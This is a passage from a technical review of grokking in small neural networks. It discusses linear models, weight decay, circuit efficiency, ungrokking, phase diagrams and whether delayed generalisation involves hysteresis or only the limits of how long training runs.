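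Everything depends on the difference D = S − T. The student's error on an input is D·x, so the test loss, meaning the average squared error on new inputs, is ‖D‖². The training loss is an average over the N training inputs, which do not vary equally in all directions unless N is much larger than d. Let νᵢ be the variance of the training inputs along direction i (an eigenvalue of their covariance matrix), and Dᵢ the part of the initial difference along it. Gradient descent with small steps shrinks each part independently, by a factor of e^(−2ηνᵢt) after t steps at learning rate η. The two losses are therefore

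training loss = Σᵢ νᵢDᵢ²e^(−4ηνᵢt)

test loss = Σᵢ Dᵢ²e^(−4ηνᵢt).

Both sums contain the same decaying terms and differ only by the factor νᵢ. An error along a direction of low variance barely affects the training loss, and for the same reason it shrinks slowly. Differentiating the second sum shows that the test loss falls at a rate of 4η times the training loss. The test loss therefore keeps falling as long as any training loss is left, but it falls slowly once the training loss is small.

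Grokking appears when Levi and colleagues convert these losses into accuracies. They count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance ε. The errors are normally distributed with a variance equal to the loss L, so the accuracy is erf(√(ε/2L)), where erf is the error function. Accuracy reaches about 95% when the loss has fallen to ε/4. The training loss reaches this value first, and the delay is the time until the test loss reaches it too.

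For a worked case, take 1,000 weights and about 1,111 training examples, so that the ratio r = d/N is 0.9, with η = 0.01 and ε = 0.001. In large random samples, the variances νᵢ lie between (1 − √r)² and (1 + √r)², which here are 0.0026 and 3.8. Both losses start at 1, and the formulas of Levi and colleagues then give these values:

| Step | Training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
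|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.051 | 66% | 11% |
| 2,400 | 0.00025 | 0.022 | 95% | 17% |
| 5,000 | 0.000064 | 0.0086 | 100% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.000013 | 0.0025 | 100% | 47% |
| 22,900 | 0.000001 | 0.00025 | 100% | 95% |

Test accuracy reaches 95% about 20,500 steps after training accuracy does, but nothing special happens to the weights at that point. If the experimenter had chosen a tolerance of 0.01, the same run with the same weights would have reached 95% on the training examples after about 600 steps and on new inputs after about 10,000, which is less than half the delay.

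Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this model is an artefact of how they define accuracy rather than a change from memorising to understanding. Their formulas closely matched simulations of the linear model and gave a good approximation for a network with a hidden layer of 200 nonlinear units.

This explanation does not carry over completely to modular arithmetic. Without weight decay, the test loss in the linear model can only fall, whereas in Power and colleagues' division experiment it rose for about 100,000 steps. In the modular-addition transformer, the test loss stays high and then drops suddenly, so the jump remains when loss is measured instead of accuracy. The linear model does show that a long delay can arise simply because training corrects some errors much more slowly than others.

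### Fast fitting followed by slow drift

In many grokking runs, weight decay is the slow process. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that weak weight decay divides training into a fast and a slow stage for a broad class of models. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. For weights w, a training loss F and weight decay λ, the weights follow

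dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw.

The theorem describes this path as λ approaches zero. Over any fixed period, the weights follow almost the same path as they would without weight decay and approach a solution that fits the training data. Over times of order 1/λ, they drift along the set of solutions with the same training loss, in the direction within that set that reduces their norm ‖w‖ fastest.

A model with two weights shows both stages. Suppose the only training example has the input (1, 0) and the answer 1, so that F = ½(w₁ − 1)², and training starts at w = (0, 2) with λ = 0.001. Within about 10 units of time, w₁ gets very close to 1. F doesn't depend on w₂, so only weight decay changes it, and w₂ = 2e^(−0.001t). If the true rule is to return the first input, the test loss is about ½w₂². It is 1.96 at t = 10, falls to 0.27 at t = 1,000 and reaches 0.0001 at t = 5,000. With half the weight decay,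 the test loss would take twice as long to fall to these levels.

The same example shows why the theorem does not cover test loss. If the true rule were instead the first input plus twice the second, the weights at t = 10 would be almost exactly right, and the drift would then raise the test loss from nearly 0 towards 2. Weight decay produces grokking only when solutions with smaller weights also generalise better. Boursier and colleagues treat that link as a common tendency but do not prove it.

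Their experiments do show it. In one, a model had to reconstruct a 20 × 20 table of numbers from half its entries. The table had rank 3, so three underlying patterns were enough to generate it. With weight decay of 0.001, the model fitted the known entries by about t = 1 but filled in the others badly, using many more than three patterns. From about t = 100 the surplus patterns began to fade, and by about t = 10,000 the model had recovered the original table.

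The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and that, without weight decay, the weights settle at a finite point. It also assumes that the solutions connected to that point form a smooth surface of local minima, with the loss curving upwards in every direction that leads off the surface. Under these assumptions, as λ approaches zero, the final weights approach points on the surface where small movements along it do not reduce the norm to first order. Such a point need not have the smallest norm of all the solutions.

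The modular-addition transformer does not meet these conditions. It is trained with cross-entropy loss, so once it answers every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by enlarging its weights, which would never converge without weight decay. Its ReLU activations are not smooth at zero, and AdamW does not follow gradient flow. The theorem therefore supports the general picture of Nanda and colleagues, in which weight decay slowly replaces one solution with another, but does not prove it for their network.

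### What this implies about barriers

Under gradient flow, the sum of the training loss and the weight-decay penalty never increases. A network that reaches a generalising solution this way therefore crosses no barrier in that sum, so a barrier cannot explain the delay before it generalises. This applies to the linear model and to every run the theorem covers.

It applies only approximately to the modular-addition transformer. Nanda and colleagues' runs had no batch noise, but steps of finite size can make training briefly unstable. Their two-layer transformers often went through such episodes, known as slingshots, which could in principle push a network over a barrier. However, many of their one-layer transformers grokked without slingshots, so barrier crossing is an unlikely explanation for those runs.

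Other grokking runs may involve a barrier, since the theorem does not rule out metastable states. The norm can have several local minima on the surface of solutions, and weak weight decay then leaves the network near whichever one it reaches. If that solution generalises poorly, the network needs noise or a change of settings to leave it.

### Smooth runs can still have a threshold

Smooth progress measures don't rule out a discontinuous transition, because they describe a single run at one setting of weight decay and data, while a phase transition concerns how the settled state changes when those settings change. The cusp model illustrates this. At b = 3, the lower state disappears at a = 2. If a is 2.01, a system that starts on the lower side moves slowly past x = −1 for about 18 units of time, then quickly to the upper state. At a = 2.0001, the delay is about 180 units. In both cases x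 changes smoothly and meets no barrier, yet at a = 1.99 the system would have stayed in the lower state, and the model has hysteresis.

The linear model has a threshold too, although of a milder type. When r is below 1, the test loss eventually reaches zero. When r is above 1, there are fewer examples than weights, and in some directions the training inputs do not vary at all. The student's errors along those directions never change, so without weight decay the test loss settles at 1 − 1/r, which is 0.09 at r = 1.1 and 0.5 at r = 2. The settled loss thus leaves zero without a jump as r passes 1. The delay, however, grows without limit as r approaches 1 from below. Levi and colleagues derive a formula for very small tolerances,

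delay ≈ ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²),

according to which moving r from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the delay about 190 times longer. This resembles a continuous transition, even though the losses in every individual run decay smoothly.

The linear model also shows that a system can depend on its past without having a barrier. If an experimenter trains the student at r = 0.9 until it matches the teacher, and then discards examples until r = 2, the student still fits the remaining examples perfectly, so the gradient is zero and its test loss stays at zero. A new student trained at r = 2 ends with a test loss of 0.5. The two procedures would give different curves of test loss against the amount of data, which would look like hysteresis, but both students lie on the same flat surface of solutions. Adding any weight decay leaves only one minimum, so both students drift to it, more slowly when weight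 decay is weaker. A search for hysteresis in grokking should therefore keep weight decay on until this drift has finished.

Nanda and colleagues varied the amount of training data and the weight decay for the modular-addition transformer. Networks trained on 10% or 20% of the sums had not generalised after 40,000 steps. Those trained on 30% to 50% grokked, with longer delays when they had less data, and those trained on 60% or more generalised almost immediately. Weight decay had a similar effect for addition modulo 53, where networks never generalised at a strength of 1 but did at 5.

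These results suggest thresholds in both data and weight decay, and later researchers have mapped such outcomes in more detail. The results do not establish what kind of thresholds these are. If training stops at step 40,000, a network that would have generalised later looks the same as one that never would. All the networks also started from random weights, so the comparison cannot test for hysteresis.

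## Shrinking the training set after grokking

Testing for hysteresis requires bringing networks to the same setting from opposite sides. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, came closest to doing this with a transformer that groks. They took networks that could already add modulo 113, removed most of the training examples and continued training. When few enough examples remained, the networks lost the general rule and went back to memorising. Networks that started from random weights needed about twice as many examples to end at the same intermediate accuracy. That gap might be hysteresis, but it also has simpler explanations.

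### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues explain grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit. For modular addition, the generalising circuit is the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues decoded. Both circuits answer the training examples correctly, but training can still lower the cross-entropy loss by enlarging the output scores. That normally requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises.

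A circuit's efficiency is the size of the scores it produces per unit of parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Suppose the generalising circuit needs a norm of 10 to give the correct answer a score of 20, and the memorising circuit needs a norm of 20 for the same score. The network can then keep the same training scores at a lower penalty by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one, which raises its test accuracy.

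The theory also requires the network to learn the generalising circuit more slowly than the memorising one, because efficiency alone doesn't explain the delay. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. On unseen inputs, the generalising table gave correct answers and the memorising table gave confident wrong ones. The simulation grokked when the generalising table needed half the norm of the memorising one but grew more slowly at first. When it needed twice the norm, the test loss never fell. When both tables grew equally fast, the test loss fell along with the training loss. The simulation shows that higher efficiency and slower learning of the generalising circuit are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks meet these conditions.

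### The critical dataset size

If a trained network's circuit already predicts a new training example, the network doesn't have to change. Otherwise, it needs extra norm to fit the example. As the dataset grows, the efficiency of a generalising circuit should therefore stay the same, because it predicts every new example, while that of a memorising circuit should fall, because it fails on almost all of them.

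Varma and colleagues tested this on networks that contained only one kind of circuit. They produced memorising networks by training on random labels, which no rule fits, and generalising networks by training on large datasets and checking that over 95% of the size of the scores came from the rotation method. For a given score on the correct answer, the norm of the memorising networks rose with dataset size, but that of the generalising networks did not. However, results varied a lot between seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones.

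For a very small dataset, memorising should be cheaper. The critical dataset size is the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. If P_gen is the norm that the generalising circuit needs for a given score, and P_mem(D) is the norm that the memorising circuit needs with D examples, then

P_mem(D_crit) = P_gen.

As a hypothetical illustration, suppose each memorised example adds 1 to the squared norm, so P_mem = √D, and that P_gen = 30. The critical size is then 900.

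The strength of weight decay doesn't appear in this equation because it multiplies the penalty on both circuits equally. Stronger weight decay should therefore make grokking faster without changing how many examples it requires. On this view, the modulo-53 networks that failed to generalise under weaker weight decay only needed longer training, provided their dataset was above the critical size.

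### Mixture or winner-takes-all

Whether the training set is above or below the critical size determines which circuit can produce the same scores with a smaller weight penalty, but a network could switch to that circuit completely or use a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues prove that, in an idealised model, the outcome depends on how fast a circuit's scores grow with its weights. Suppose that multiplying all of a circuit's weights by c multiplies its scores by c^κ. If the circuit needs a weight norm of P for a score of 1, it needs a norm of w^(1/κ)P for a score of w. The penalty is proportional to the squared norm, w^(2/κ)P².

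Suppose two circuits with P = 1 must together produce a score of 10. With κ = 1.2, the weight-decay penalty is 46.4 if one circuit produces the whole score and 29.2 if they split it equally, so the network should use both. With κ = 3, the penalty is 4.6 for one circuit and 5.8 for an equal split, so the network should use only one.

For κ below 2, the lowest-loss mixture has the strengths

w_gen/w_mem = (P_mem/P_gen)^(2κ/(2 − κ)).

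The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent 3. In the illustration with a critical size of 900, the ratio is 0.35 at 450 examples, 1 at 900 and 2.8 at 1,800, with no jump. Test accuracy could still change abruptly, because the network gives whichever answer has the higher score on an unseen sum.

The theorem concerns only the solution with the lowest loss, but the same formula shows when hysteresis is possible. For κ below 2, both the penalty and the cross-entropy loss are convex in the two strengths, so there is only one minimum and the starting point eventually stops mattering. For κ above 2, adding a little of the missing circuit raises the penalty more than it lowers the training loss, so both a memorising and a generalising network can be stable over a range of training-set sizes around the critical one.

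Varma and colleagues leave open whether κ is above or below 2 in real networks. Signals in a one-layer transformer pass through at least four weight matrices between input and output, which suggests a κ above 2. But some networks in the experiments ended with a mixture, which fits a κ below 2 better.

### Ungrokking

Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, then continued training on only a subset, using AdamW with the whole subset in every step. They tested seven subset sizes, from 390 to 1,494 examples (3% to 12% of the sums), with ten seeds at each size.

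Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but on the smallest subsets test accuracy fell from 100% to almost zero. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, the common loss of old abilities when networks train on new material, because these networks received no new examples.

Final test accuracy drops sharply below a certain subset size, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincide. Nine other tasks in modular arithmetic and the algebra of permutations gave similar results after 100,000 further training steps. For most of them, the drop again came at about the same subset size whatever the strength of weight decay. This is good evidence for the theory, because few other explanations of grokking predict it.

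The drop is less sharp than it first appears. At intermediate training-set sizes, some networks settled at middling test accuracy, which should not have happened if they had crossed a cusp-like threshold as the training set shrank. When Varma and colleagues grouped networks by parameter norm, accuracy varied smoothly with the number of examples. They also compared how much each circuit contributed to the score of the correct answer. As dataset size changed, the ratio changed steadily over six orders of magnitude, although they warn that their measure tends to overstate the generalising circuit's contribution.

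The results are harder to interpret because the starting networks had trained on every sum, including those later used as the test set. Any remaining memory of those examples would raise test accuracy as the training set shrank. Weight decay should erase such memories over a long training run, but starting from networks that had grokked on 30% of the sums would remove the doubt.

### Semi-grokking

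If mixtures are possible, a network trained from random weights on a dataset near the critical size should show a delayed rise to moderate test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. Semi-grokking is hard to find because grokking takes much longer on small datasets, the critical size varies between seeds, and accuracy is very sensitive to the balance between the circuits.

They therefore trained ten seeds at each of 20 training-set sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 examples. They chose sizes somewhat above their estimate of the typical critical size so that the two circuits would be evenly balanced in a few seeds, those with an unusually inefficient generalising circuit or an unusually efficient memorising one. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, including one with a test accuracy of 83%.

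Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps and then generalised fully. In one run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million steps and stayed there for another 10 million. It then rose to 100% as the parameter norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues speculate that the network had found a more efficient version of the generalising circuit. They also guess that, with more training, many of the semi-grokked runs would have generalised fully and many of the runs stuck at low accuracy would have generalised at least partly.

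*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports a second set of experiments, in which models with a hidden size of 64 generalised partially when they had between 2,000 and 3,000 examples. However, the results are averages over 11 seeds. An average of 50% would support mixtures only if each network reached about 50%, but it could also come from half the networks generalising and half not.

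### The two directions compared

Varma and colleagues set the two experiments side by side in an appendix:

| | Starting from a network trained on all sums | Starting from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset sizes | 7, from 390 to 1,494 | 20, from 1,500 to 2,050 |
| Seeds per size | 10 | 10 |
| Size at which test accuracy ends near 70% | about 800 to 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| Accuracy against dataset size | smooth | irregular |

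The gap looks like a hysteresis loop, in which networks that have learned the general rule keep it on datasets too small for a new network to find it. At equal dataset sizes, the networks that started out generalising also always ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. The starting point therefore affected where training ended, or at least where it was when the experimenters judged that it had converged.

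The factor of two is much weaker evidence, because the figure of 2,000 comes from a single run. Varma and colleagues chose that range of sizes to find unusual seeds, so the network that reached only 70% with 2,000 examples probably had one. The run with 1,532 examples eventually reached 100%, so seed and training time matter a lot within this range. The two sweeps also have no dataset size in common.

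Unfinished training could explain much of the gap. Ungrokking is fast because the network already has the general rule and can easily memorise a small dataset. A network starting from random weights can take millions of steps to build the generalising circuit, because the memorising one already fits the data. Stopping both experiments before the slower one finishes would make the upward threshold look too high, as slow relaxation does in any sweep.

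The difference in loss also fits this explanation better than it fits a first-order transition. If the transition were first-order, then just below the critical training-set size, a network that started out generalising should remain for a while in a state with a higher loss than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues found a lower loss for the networks that started out generalising in every case, so only the networks with random starts seem to have been stuck in a higher-loss state. But they compared training losses, and a proper test would have to include the weight-decay penalty.

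The long plateau at 1,532 examples is also weak evidence for a metastable state. The network left the plateau after 10 million steps, although it trained on all its examples at every step and so had no batch noise to carry it over a barrier. Slow drift therefore seems more likely. A barrier is still possible, because test accuracy sometimes spiked in the semi-grokking runs, and such brief instabilities might push a network over it.

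There may also be more than two states, since the rotation method may be more efficient with some frequencies than with others. Training on the full table may lead to a very efficient version, which memorisation can displace only when very few examples remain. A network that starts from random weights with 2,000 examples may find a less efficient version, which memorisation can displace at a larger dataset size. Training history would then matter because it determines which generalising circuit a network has. Varma and colleagues lean towards this view and call the critical dataset size an "oversimplified concept".

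Their results therefore show that history matters over very long training runs, but they don't establish hysteresis.

### Later experiments on small datasets

Later work strengthens the case that many apparent thresholds depend on the length of training. *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) describes 25% of the table as a limit below which generalisation becomes impossible. But its runs lasted at most 30,000 steps, and one of the networks described above generalised from 12% of the table after 18 million steps. This 600-fold difference in training time may explain the different results, although the architectures and loss functions also differ somewhat.

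Other papers measure how quickly the delay grows as the training set shrinks. In *ILDR* (2026), a paper on detecting grokking early, networks grokked after 3,800 steps with 30% of the data and after 15,800 with 20%. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a power law to 297 runs that grokked and finds that halving the training fraction makes grokking take about four times as long. The fit leaves out runs that never grokked, so it may understate the delay near the threshold. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports that grokking time falls from 3,500 steps to 500 as the dataset grows past the critical size, while memorisation time hardly changes.

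Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi also ran an experiment that comes close to comparing two starting points. They trained a network that had grokked arithmetic modulo 113 on the same operation modulo 107. It generalised quickly, even with less data than a new network needed in their experiments. With the smallest datasets, it first reached about 92% accuracy and then jumped to 100% at around 28,000 steps. Earlier training can therefore help a network a great deal on a small dataset. But the experiment doesn't show two stable states, because the task had changed and new networks might have caught up in a longer run.

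The same paper challenges the role of weight decay. A new network trained on a grokked network's output probabilities (distillation) generalised without weight decay while its parameter norm grew. Those probabilities contain information that ordinary labels don't, so the result doesn't directly contradict the efficiency theory. Varma and colleagues already concede that their theory is incomplete, because networks can grok without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent alone may also tend towards efficient circuits.

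Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, found that a rule learned by small language models was easier to destroy than to restore by changing the training data. The rule was to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he". Models trained on simple stories normally keep the rule, but replacing all the supporting pronouns with contrary ones destroyed it in all three seeds. Models trained on web text learn the rule and then lose it. Adding supporting sentences to the web text, at up to three times their density in the stories, never restored the rule in a run that passed the controls.

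Removing evidence and adding it had unequal effects, which resembles hysteresis, but Li and Sreedhar trained models on the edited corpora from the start rather than moving one trained model back and forth. They also removed evidence from one corpus and added it to another, so the two curves do not form a loop. The added sentences used different names from the tests, so a model had to generalise across names to recover.

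### An experiment that would decide

None of these experiments removes examples from a grokked network's training set and then restores them. An experimenter could start with networks that have grokked on 30% of the sums modulo 113, remove examples in a fixed order until the networks ungrok, and restore them in reverse order, so that the training set at each size is the same in both directions. Training new networks from random weights on those sets would show how much the starting point matters.

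The upward direction would be slow but feasible for networks this small, since 18 million steps take ten hours at 500 steps per second. If the gap between the directions persists in longer runs, the experimenter should compare the two groups' total loss, including the weight-decay penalty. In a first-order transition, the generalising networks would have the lower loss at the upper end of the gap, and the memorising networks would have it at the lower end. If the networks instead settle at many different levels depending on which frequencies they use, the explanation based on several competing circuits would be more likely.

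A faster version could use networks that are only partway through ungrokking. The experimenter would save copies while the generalising circuit is fading, return enough examples to bring each copy's training set to the same size inside the gap, and observe whether the circuit grows or continues to fade. If there is only one stable state, the circuit should recover in every copy, however little of it is left, but if there are two, it should recover only in copies where it is still above a certain strength. This would test directly for bistability without waiting millions of steps for a new circuit to form.

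## Maps of grokking over weight decay, learning rate and data

Researchers often use a phase diagram to show how the outcome of training depends on the settings. They train a separate network for each point on a grid, for example 40 learning rates by 40 strengths of weight decay, then label each run by how it ended and draw boundaries between regions with different labels. In physics, such a diagram describes settled states, like ice or steam at a given temperature and pressure. A training run, however, may stop before the network has settled. A boundary between memorising and generalising networks may therefore mark a real threshold, or it may only mark where training stopped before the networks could generalise.

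Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) introduced the usual labels for the regions of these maps in *Towards Understanding Grokking*. In the comprehension region, networks learn the training data and generalise at about the same time. In the grokking region they generalise much later, in the memorisation region they learn only the training data, and in the confusion region they don't learn even that.

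The linear model of Levi and colleagues shows how a limit on training time can hide a real threshold. The model generalises only when the ratio of weights to examples is below 1, and the delay is very long just below that threshold. At a learning rate of 0.01, their formula gives a delay of about 56,000 steps at a ratio of 0.9 and 290,000 at 0.95. A map made from runs of 200,000 steps would therefore put the edge of generalisation below 0.95, and longer runs would move it closer to 1.

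### A boundary set by the length of the run

The largest recent map covers learning rate and weight decay. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) trained 1,890 small transformers on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 42 learning rates and 45 weight decay strengths. Each model had one block of width 32 and trained for 60,000 steps on 368 of the 529 possible sums. All runs used the same random seed and plain gradient descent on the full training set, so there was no batch noise. The loss was the squared error of the output probabilities.

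Pracher and colleagues counted a run as grokking if training and test accuracy both ended above 90%, and as memorisation if only training accuracy did. They labelled runs "forgetting" if training accuracy passed 90% but later fell below it, and the rest "no fitting". Since the grokking label doesn't require a delay in generalisation, it also includes networks that Liu and colleagues would have classed as comprehension.

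At weak weight decay, networks memorised when the learning rate was low and grokked when it was higher. For each strength of weight decay λ, Pracher and colleagues placed the boundary halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between the last learning rate that led to memorisation and the first that led to grokking. Over the range they fitted, the boundary follows

η = A/λ, with A = 0.0000169.

A limit on training steps would produce a curve of this shape. If a network needs c/(ηλ) steps to generalise, a run of T steps is long enough only when ηλ is at least c/T, so the boundary is η = c/(Tλ). For the runs that grokked, Pracher and colleagues recorded the step at which test accuracy first reached 80% and multiplied it by ηλ. The median was 0.920. Dividing this by the run length of 60,000 steps gives an expected A of 0.0000153, about 9% below the fitted value, while the individual boundary points scatter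 around the fitted curve by about 11%. We would expect the estimate to be slightly low, because the grokking label requires 90% test accuracy rather than 80%.

A second map covers 7,560 networks with one hidden layer and no attention, each trained for 24,000 steps. For one run, the paper gives the settings and the step at which test accuracy reached 90%, which allows a rough version of the same check.

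| | Transformer | Network without attention |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per run | 60,000 | 24,000 |
| ηλ at the fitted boundary | 0.0000169 | 0.000109 |
| The same, times steps per run | 1.01 | 2.62 |
| ηλ times steps needed to generalise | 0.920 (median) | 2.32 (one run) |

In both maps, the boundary lies about where networks need the whole run to generalise. Pracher and colleagues call it a finite-training boundary, and it should move if the runs are longer. With 600,000 steps, the transformers should grok at about a tenth of the learning rate they need now for the same weight decay. One network without attention that they present as an example of memorisation had a learning rate of 0.87 and a weight decay of 0.000033. By the same scaling, it should generalise after about 81,000 steps, which would be easy to check.

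### Why the theory behind the map predicts no hysteresis

Pracher and colleagues derived the 1/(ηλ) scaling from a mechanism in which weight decay helps a network learn the general rule. Their theory uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small change in the weights can change the outputs. The kernel has a strength Λ along each pattern in the outputs. For modular addition, the useful patterns are the waves that the rotation method uses.

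Weight decay keeps a network from fitting the training data exactly, because it constantly pulls the outputs towards zero. In a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, the share of a pattern that remains unlearned is about 2λ/(Λ + 2λ), where λ is weight decay in suitably scaled units. With λ = 0.1, this is 50% when Λ is 0.2 but only 10% when Λ is 1.8. The remaining error keeps changing the weights after training accuracy has reached 100%. It strengthens the kernel along the useful pattern, while weight decay weakens it:

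dΛ/dt = 2λ(ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ).

Here y is the size of the pattern in the correct answers, and a measures how strongly the error feeds back into the kernel. The right side is positive when Λ is small and negative when it is large, so Λ approaches the same value from either direction:

Λ* = −λ + √(λ² + ay).

Suppose ay = 1 and the network generalises once Λ reaches 0.8. At weight decay λ = 0.15, Λ settles at 0.86, so the network generalises. At λ = 0.3, Λ settles at 0.74, so it never does. The threshold is λ = 0.225, whether weight decay is rising or falling. Test accuracy could still change abruptly there if many unseen examples need about the same Λ, but Λ itself would change smoothly, which makes the change a crossover.

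The equation therefore has one real limit at strong weight decay and the time limit at weak weight decay. The delay grows without bound near the real limit, but only logarithmically. Pracher and colleagues place this limit at a weight decay of 0.0007 in the map of networks without attention, and the networks stop fitting the training data at about 0.0008. They did not move the weight decay of trained networks across either boundary and back, so the map doesn't test the prediction of a single stable state.

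The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the time limit. The equation follows a single wave and treats a as constant. To match the boundary, Pracher and colleagues inferred the starting and required values of Λ from the map instead of measuring them in networks. The inferred values differ by only 0.03%, and the fit requires an extra factor of 25 in the predicted time. The 1/(ηλ) scaling doesn't establish the mechanism either, since linear models with fixed features have the same scaling, as they point out.

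An experiment with 40 pairs of networks supports this more directly. The networks in each pair started with the same weights and data, but for the first 3,000 steps an extra penalty pushed one network's kernel towards that of a trained network. Test accuracy reached 50% after an average of 13,500 steps with the penalty and 20,200 without it. So a network's early history can shift the onset of generalisation by thousands of steps, even in a system that has only one stable state in theory.

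### How much weight decay is enough

If the delay is proportional to 1/λ, the smallest weight decay that produces grokking also depends on the length of training. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, largely avoided this problem by allowing more steps at weaker weight decay, from up to 30,000 at 1.0 to up to 250,000 at 0.1. Xu trained two-layer transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97 at the same time, using half of the input pairs for each operation, AdamW and a learning rate of 0.001. The table gives the step at which test accuracy on addition reached 90%, averaged over three seeds.

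| Weight decay λ | Steps to grok addition | ηλ × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9.8 |
| 0 | never | – |

Every network with nonzero weight decay grokked. If training had stopped at 30,000 steps, the map would have shown a weight decay threshold between 0.2 and 0.3, even though these networks grok on both sides of it when trained longer.

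Xu proposes a critical weight decay near 0.3, which separates fast from slow grokking. The grokking times don't support this, since the product in the last column changes little between 0.5 and 0.1. The curvature of the loss is better evidence for separating the two groups. The most negative curvature was between −36 and −63 at weight decays of 0.5 and above, but around −15 at 0.3 and below. Training may take a different path at strong weight decay, but this wouldn't show that the networks end in different states.

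Without weight decay, none of Xu's networks generalised in runs of 50,000 to 250,000 steps, including those also trained on a third operation. Xu concludes that weight decay is essential. However, the 1/λ scaling predicts that 250,000 steps would also be too few for any weight decay below about 0.04, so the failure at zero could be the end point of a steady slowdown rather than a separate regime. Power and colleagues' division experiment grokked without weight decay after close to a million steps, so weight decay isn't essential in general.

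Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, instead estimated a numerical weight-decay threshold for grokking from 210 runs of a four-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, with 13 strengths of weight decay and 10 to 30 seeds at each. An S-shaped curve fitted to the share of runs that grokked crosses one half at a weight decay of 0.0158 (95% interval 0.0109 to 0.0200). Well above this value, nearly all runs grokked, in 1,090 epochs (passes through the training data) at a strength of 0.1 and 83 at 2.0. At a strength of 10, the networks failed in a different way, with all their attention heads producing identical patterns.

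The interval describes the uncertainty of the estimate under only one training procedure. From 280 runs of 10,000 epochs each, covering four arithmetic operations and two model sizes, Verma estimated thresholds of 0.0077 for the smaller model and 0.0128 for the larger. The interval for the smaller model, 0.0056 to 0.0106, doesn't overlap with the original interval. Other architectures, also trained for 10,000 epochs, had thresholds between 0.0144 and 0.0511.

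Verma's own explanation of the threshold makes it a time limit. It assumes that the size of the weights falls exponentially towards its final value, and that a network groks once it has completed a fraction p of the fall. In a run of length T, the smallest sufficient weight decay is then

λ_c = −ln(1 − p)/(ηκT),

where κ is a correction for AdamW that Verma fitted to measured weights. With p = 0.99, η = 0.001, κ = 18.6 and T = 20,000 epochs, the threshold is 0.0124, which lies within the measured interval. Doubling T would halve it. The agreement is only approximate, because κ ranged from 8 to 19 across five seeds and requiring p = 0.9 instead of 0.99 would also halve the result.

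Verma also reports that, above the threshold, the time to grok follows a power law in λ − 0.0158. Under this formula, the time would grow to infinity as λ approaches the threshold, which could happen at a true transition. But the times fall about thirteenfold between λ = 0.1 and λ = 2.0, and a power law in λ itself, roughly λ^(−0.86), gives the same fall without diverging at any positive λ. Runs closer to the threshold could distinguish the two formulas, but the fit uses only runs that grokked, so it leaves out the slowest runs there.

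A simple model in the same paper shows what a real exchange of preferred states would require. Suppose a memorising solution has training loss ℓ_M and complexity ω_M, a generalising one has ℓ_G and ω_G, and weight decay adds λ times the complexity to the loss. The generalising solution has the lower total when

λ > (ℓ_G − ℓ_M)/(ω_M − ω_G).

If the two solutions fit the training data equally well, the threshold is zero, so any positive weight decay favours the simpler one. This agrees with Varma and colleagues' claim that, given enough data, weaker weight decay delays grokking without preventing it. The threshold would be positive only if the generalising solution fit the training data worse, which Verma did not measure.

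### Generalisation that collapses late

Longer training can also reverse a run's label. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, reported that test accuracy can collapse long after a network has grokked, which they call anti-grokking. Verma saw something similar when training transformers for 20,000 epochs, far past when they generalised. In one seed with a weight decay of 1.0, test accuracy fell to 46%.

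Other seeds with the same settings kept their test accuracy or recovered it. Verma ran five seeds at each of four weight decay strengths. All five still generalised at the end at 0.1, four at 0.5, three at 1.0 and four at 2.0. Verma reads this as more frequent collapse at stronger weight decay, but only four of the 20 runs collapsed. If all runs were equally likely to collapse, all four collapses would fall outside the 0.1 group about 28% of the time.

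There is also no reliable warning sign of the collapse yet. Prakash and Martin linked it to heavy tails in the spectra of the weight matrices, meaning an unusually large share of very large eigenvalues. In the run Verma examined, the tails became heavy by epoch 500, as the network began to generalise, and stayed heavy for the rest of training. Verma also trained a classifier to predict whether a network would grok and keep its accuracy, using measurements from epoch 1,000 that included how similar the attention heads were. On 50 new runs, the classifier ranked a successful run above an unsuccessful one about 80% of the time, below the 85% Verma had set in advance as the requirement.

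The collapses may happen because the generalising state is unstable under these settings, or because AdamW occasionally pushes a network out of it, as in the brief instabilities that Nanda and colleagues observed. The recoveries make the second explanation more likely, although nobody has tested it by reducing the learning rate after grokking. Either way, a hysteresis experiment needs control runs with constant settings. Otherwise, a collapse that would have happened anyway could be mistaken for an effect of lowering weight decay or removing data.

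### Using the modulus as a system size

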